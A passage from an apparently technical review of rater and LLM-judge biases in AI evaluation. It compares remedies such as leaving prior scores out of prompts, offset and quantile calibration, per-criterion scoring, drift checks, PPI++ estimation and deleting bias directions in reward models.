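Training can turn this small lead into a large difference in behavior. Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is 3.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

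Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are as informative as labels from about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not increase it.

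All of these figures are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session or change abruptly when the work changes. They also predict that affected models would be especially comforting on distressing topics. Outsiders could test that prediction, but a company might have designed its model to be comforting on those topics.

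A more direct test would repeat a few pairs of responses at random points in each rater's session. If the same person chose the comforting response more often after distressing work, differences between the pairs could not explain the change. Randomly assigning some raters to less distressing work would then distinguish strain from ordinary fatigue.

### When a rater effect is a difference in values

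Correcting for rater effects treats differences between people as errors, but they may not be. Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between their clinicians are legitimate, because some experts accept a wider range of answers and others have stricter criteria. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier work in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced what they labeled as toxic. They also review work in which models that kept individual perspectives could outperform those trained on majority votes.

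Combining several raters' judgments is a much older idea than AI. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1949 study by Wiseman, who combined four examiners' marks for each essay and did not expect the examiners to agree. Wiseman reported a reliability of up to 0.946 for the combined mark, though later researchers questioned the figure.

Shrinkage pulls the estimates for raters with few ratings furthest towards the average, so if members of a minority contribute fewer ratings, it weakens their views the most. Raj acknowledges this and recommends checking the effect on minority raters. Adjusting by demographic group would not be a substitute, since the only clear link was between gender and the offset, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance.

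Raj also concludes that the differences in slope on PRISM come mostly from differences in values, because the slopes differed by about 16 times as much as the noise. But that ratio shows only that the differences in slope are stable. A rater who always gives scores between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale may care little about the difference between two responses, or may avoid extreme numbers.

The objection is a weak reason not to remove severity when a developer builds preferences from ratings. Adding 0.8 to all of a harsh rater's scores does not change which responses that rater prefers. Without the correction, some of the preferences depend on which rater happened to score each response rather than on anybody's values.

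The objection that correcting for severity removes real opinions is stronger when the rating is an absolute judgment. One of Raj's datasets contains ratings of how harmful AI outputs are. A person who rates everything as more harmful than others do may have a lower tolerance for harm. If the developer will block outputs above a certain level of harm, correcting for that person's severity removes their opinion about where the limit should be.

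To find out why a rater is harsh, a developer could ask all the raters to score some responses with undisputed faults, such as wrong arithmetic. A rater who is harsh on those too probably has a habit of using low scores, but one who is harsh only on, say, medical advice may have a different standard for it. The developer should not average out that different standard without a reason.

Another option is to correct only large discrepancies. To avoid replacing one legitimate mark with another, one procedure in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* keeps the original mark if a second mark differs from it by no more than a set tolerance, say three marks.

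Pairwise preferences can also completely hide disagreements about values. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed group. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A > B > C and the other half ranks them C > B > A, while a second population is split evenly between B > A > C and C > A > B. In both populations, every pair splits 50–50. If each comparison comes from a different anonymous person, the two populations produce identical data, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the two populations.

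## Which corrections work for automated scores?

The surest way to stop an earlier score from shifting a judge's rating is to leave that score out of the prompt. A few dozen human-scored texts are enough to correct most of a judge's average harshness or leniency. Neither correction makes the judge's scores agree with human scores on individual texts.

### Instructions in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additional instructions on GPT-4.1, using the summary on which its rating had followed the prior score. The first was to analyze each criterion step by step, with evidence from the text, before scoring. The second was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices.

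| Added instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Rise per point of prior score | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 | |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 | 18% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 6% |

Step-by-step analysis increased the drop by almost half. The warning flattened the slope, so prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 led to the same rating, but that rating was 0.46 points too low. In the earlier notation, the warning reduced the pull $w$ to about zero, while the harshness $h$ went from about zero to −0.46. Because a flat slope doesn't rule out such an error, a developer also has to compare the ratings with those from a prompt without metadata.

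Both prompts in that comparison must contain the warning, because the warning itself made GPT-4.1 more lenient. Comparing 4.04 with the original 4.25 would make it look as if the warning had halved the drop.

The warning did better in the compliance system. When the prompt contained a randomly chosen wrong label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points without an added instruction. With the warning, the net change was 0.0 points (95% interval −5.0 to +4.6), although 7 of 163 correct answers still switched to the supplied label. The warning also gave only partial protection in cases that the older classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them when the prompt included the warning alone, and 22.5% when it also included the old label. Step-by-step analysis lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0% even without a label in the prompt.

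Reasoning has mixed effects on estimates too. Huang and colleagues had two small models set out a standard for their answer before giving it. After a comparison question, the share of questions with a clear anchoring effect fell from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. After an unrelated number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Telling the models to think carefully did not help overall.

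Removing the number makes these instructions unnecessary, because the judge then receives the same prompt that served as the baseline in the experiments. The software can keep the old score in its records without showing it to the judge. Ratings that a judge has already given with a prior score in view are harder to repair. In principle, a developer could reverse the earlier formula and calculate

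$$s_0 = \frac{s(a) - h - w\,a}{1 - w},$$

but $h$ and $w$ differed between GPT-4.1's two texts, so fixed values would miscorrect many ratings. Scoring the texts again is safer.

### Correcting severity with human scores

A developer can use a calibration set to correct a judge's scores without changing the judge. The simplest correction adds a constant equal to the average human score minus the average judge score. A linear correction also stretches or shrinks the scale, usually by fitting a straight line that predicts the human score from the judge's.

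| | Human | Judge | Judge plus 1 | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Text 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Text 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Text 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Typical error | | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The judge's scores are one point too low on average and too close to the middle of the scale. Adding 1 to each score corrects the mean, but it makes Text 1's score less accurate and leaves Text 4's two points too low. The best-fitting line, 5 + 2 × (judge's score − 4), restores the spread. Neither correction can separate Text 1 from Text 2, because the judge gave them the same score.

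Sunkavalli tested such corrections on the Portuguese essays, using up to 100 of them as a calibration set and measuring the error on 400 others. Averaged over the twelve judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160 with a constant offset and to 154 with a linear correction. The difference between the two corrections is too small to be sure of. With an offset, ten human-scored essays reduced the error to 167 points, and thirty reduced it to 162.

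The remaining error is large because an offset corrects only a judge's average harshness or leniency. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Nova Lite was 148 points too harsh on average and had a root-mean-square error of 216 points, so a perfect offset would leave an error of $\sqrt{216^2 - 148^2}$, or 157 points. Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points too lenient on average, so a perfect offset would reduce its error only from 183 to 181 points.

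With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an offset based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The offset reduced total errors from 57% to 26% of essays, but Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the human scores.

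A constant offset also fails when severity depends on the material, as it did in the hate-speech audit. If a judge scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low, an offset based on the average essay will be wrong for both groups. An offset estimated with a plain prompt will also be wrong when the prompt includes a prior score that shifts the judge's ratings.

### Matching the whole distribution

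Equipercentile equating, also called quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. If 80% of a judge's scores are 3 or lower, and 80% of human scores are 4 or lower, a 3 becomes a 4. In Sunkavalli's test, this left an error of 178 points, which was larger than the error left by a simple offset.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result to overfitting, meaning that the correction followed chance features of the 100 essays. But a larger calibration set would probably not have helped much. If human scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and correlate with the judge's scores at $r$, a fitted line and a correction that reproduces the full human spread leave typical errors of about

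$$s\sqrt{1-r^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

Here $s$ is about 180 and $r$ averages about 0.52, which gives errors of 154 points for the line and 176 for quantile matching, almost exactly what Sunkavalli measured. The line does better because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average, and quantile matching does not.

In a larger comparison, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections on four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five datasets with five-point scales. Fourteen of the corrections significantly improved on the raw scores, and a version of the same method, quantile matching, ranked best overall. One measure was how closely the corrected scores matched the human distribution, which quantile matching is designed to reproduce. A five-point scale also has far fewer percentiles to estimate than a 1,000-point one.

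A fitted line therefore suits a developer who wants the smallest error on each text, while quantile matching suits one who wants the right share of texts at each level. In Sunkavalli's pass-mark test, 14% of texts wrongly failed under quantile matching and another 14% wrongly passed, so the overall pass rate was about right even though 28% of the decisions were wrong.

None of this improves a judge's ranking of texts. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. The end of the scale can also limit a correction. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used about 300 expert scores to fit a correction curve for three judges that were too strict. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises. The correction removed the average offset but narrowed the range of scores, because low scores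 had room to rise and those near the maximum of 5 did not.

More flexible corrections need more human scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution. With 100 human-scored items, the linear correction matched the distribution better and did equally well on individual items. With 1,500, the network did better on every measure. But extra human scores do not always help. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling with a larger calibration set did not reproduce the improvement from putting human-rated examples in the prompt.

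### A separate call for each criterion

Halo requires a different correction, because rescaling a total score cannot separate the sub-scores. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays on one criterion per call. The median correlation between residuals fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six judges.

Scoring five criteria separately takes five times as many calls, and each call has to include the whole essay. Separate calls can also change a judge's severity, as they did for MiniMax M2.5 in the hate-speech audit, so the developer should calibrate after switching. Scores calibrated on single-call ratings would carry the wrong offset.

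### Checking a judge after a model update

A developer can detect drift by comparing the scores that the old and new versions of a judge give to the same texts. This check needs no human scores, and it can use stored scores from the old version if the provider has withdrawn that version.

Sunkavalli simulated the check with 20 essays and a paired t-test, which compares the average change in score with its standard error. The test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about 5% of cases where nothing had changed. It detected the fifth, a 19-point shift from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, less often. If the changes on individual essays have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the study, the standard error with 20 essays is 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so this shift is only 1.8 standard errors. With 100 essays it is 4.0 standard errors, and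 Sunkavalli found that the test almost always detects it.

Monitoring agreement with human scores works less well. A check based on weighted kappa detected the 133-point shift from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in only 77% of simulations with 20 essays.

A developer who detects a shift needs to calibrate the new version separately. Without that calibration, students whose writing had not changed would appear to have lost 133 points when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average and kept it within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulations.

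### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps when their errors differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct a panel of ten without any human labels. The judges compared answers from ten models in pairs, and each judge's choices produced a separate set of Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After each comparison, the rating of model $i$ changes by

$$K(r - \hat p),$$

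where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat p$ is the win probability predicted from the current ratings, and $K$ is normally a constant. A small neural network replaced $K$ and $r$ with values that depend on the comparison, including how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. That allows it to discount a judge's preference for its own style. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the panel's average.

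On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63%, and the average judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Simply averaging the panel's scores did better, at 0.89, so a developer who has already run all ten judges has little reason to use the network. It might be useful later for correcting one judge without running the whole panel. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten models.

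Agreement between judges is a poor measure of success here. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed slightly more, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value. They also warn that the method can reinforce a bias shared by most of the panel.

Choosing a separate panel of judges for each text has not clearly helped. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trained a system to do this and tested it on two datasets of summaries from sources it had not seen, where the task was to score whether the source text supported each summary. The system's rank correlation with human scores was 0.70 on the first dataset and 0.63 on the second, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a fixed panel. One judge alone, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.68 on both.

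### Estimating an average from a few human labels

Often a developer needs only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. The developer can then have a judge label thousands of answers, have people label a random few hundred, and combine the two sets of labels.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, uses the judge's error rates. Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of good answers it passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad answers it fails. The estimated share of good answers is

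$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge passes 55% of answers, $q_1$ is 0.8 and $q_0$ is 0.7, the estimate is 0.25/0.5, or 50%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. An error of one percentage point in $\hat p$ becomes two points in the estimate when J is 0.5, and nearly seven when J is 0.15.

Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labeled answers. If the judge passes 56% of those and people pass 50%, the 55% becomes 49%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average $\bar Y$ and adds a weighted adjustment:

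$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the human-labeled answers. The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate then relies on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these estimators in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the human choices, about 41 to 49 per pair of models, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about as often as they should, and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for a number between 0 and 1. In some cases, none of the intervals based on the raw judge labels contained the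 true rate.

The judges contributed little to this success. With 49 human labels and a win rate near 50%, those labels alone give a 90% interval about 0.24 wide. A judge can narrow the interval only if its labels correlate with human ones. With unlimited judge labels and a correlation of $\rho$, PPI++ can at best multiply the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. Adding the judge to 100 human labels then gives at most the precision of about 278 human labels alone if the correlation is 0.8, and of about 104 if it is 0.2.

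Comparing two models is riskier, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, using one calibration set for both models, put it 33.0 points behind. The correction increased the error because the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

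Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between these values, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. Calculating these values requires human labels for every model, so a shared calibration set reduces labeling by much less than expected.

### Removing a bias inside a reward model

A developer with access to a reward model's weights can try to remove a bias from its hidden states. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. To find a direction for length, they took the average hidden state for long correct answers to math problems and subtracted the average for short correct answers to the same problems. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$. Before the model computes a reward, the hidden state $h$ becomes

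$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

which deletes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ and keeps the rest.

The method reduced biases related to answer length and expressions of uncertainty, and for some models biases related to an answer's position. In an older model that rewarded long answers, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2. When the five models each picked the best of 64 solutions to math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their test only ruled out a loss of five points or more.

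The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases where they would otherwise have chosen correctly. Deleting a direction for agreement could not reduce this bias without side effects, such as making the models less likely to follow correct suggestions.

Fein and colleagues' test of user suggestions is the closest to a test of anchoring, because a suggestion, like a prior score, can be right or wrong. Deleting a single direction may therefore not cure anchoring either. The average difference between hidden states with and without a prior score would mostly capture the shift common to all responses, which cancels when a developer ranks responses to one prompt. The harmful part of the shift varies from response to response, and one direction may miss it.

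### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the number out of the prompt | Anchoring | None | Recreates the baseline prompt in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues |
| Warning to ignore metadata | Anchoring | 6% more tokens | Worked for one set of labels, failed for one scored summary |
| Step-by-step analysis | Anchoring | 18% more tokens | Enlarged the shift on one summary; unclear benefit for labels |
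| Offset or linear correction | Severity; the linear version also corrects the spread | 30 to 100 human scores per judge, rubric and version | Error fell from 191 to 160 or 154 points (Sunkavalli) |
| Quantile matching | Wrong distribution of scores | Human scores, more of them on a fine scale | Best of 17 methods on five-point scales (Subasic and colleagues); worse than an offset on essays |
| One call per criterion | Halo | One call for each criterion | Halved the correlation between residuals for six judges |
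| Re-scoring 20 texts | Drift after an update | 20 texts, no human scores | Reliably caught four of five version changes |
| Panel with learned correction | Biases of individual judges | Several judges and a trained network | Helped single judges, but a plain average did better (Zhang and colleagues) |
| PPI++ | Bias in an average | Human labels for each model compared | Valid intervals, but little gain from weak judges (Chen and colleagues) |
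| Rogan–Gladen | Bias in an average | Human labels, reusable only if error rates are stable | Very wide intervals; wrong winner in one comparison (Fiedler) |
| Deleting a direction in a reward model | Length, uncertainty and position biases | Access to weights and paired examples | Worked for simple biases, failed for agreement with users |
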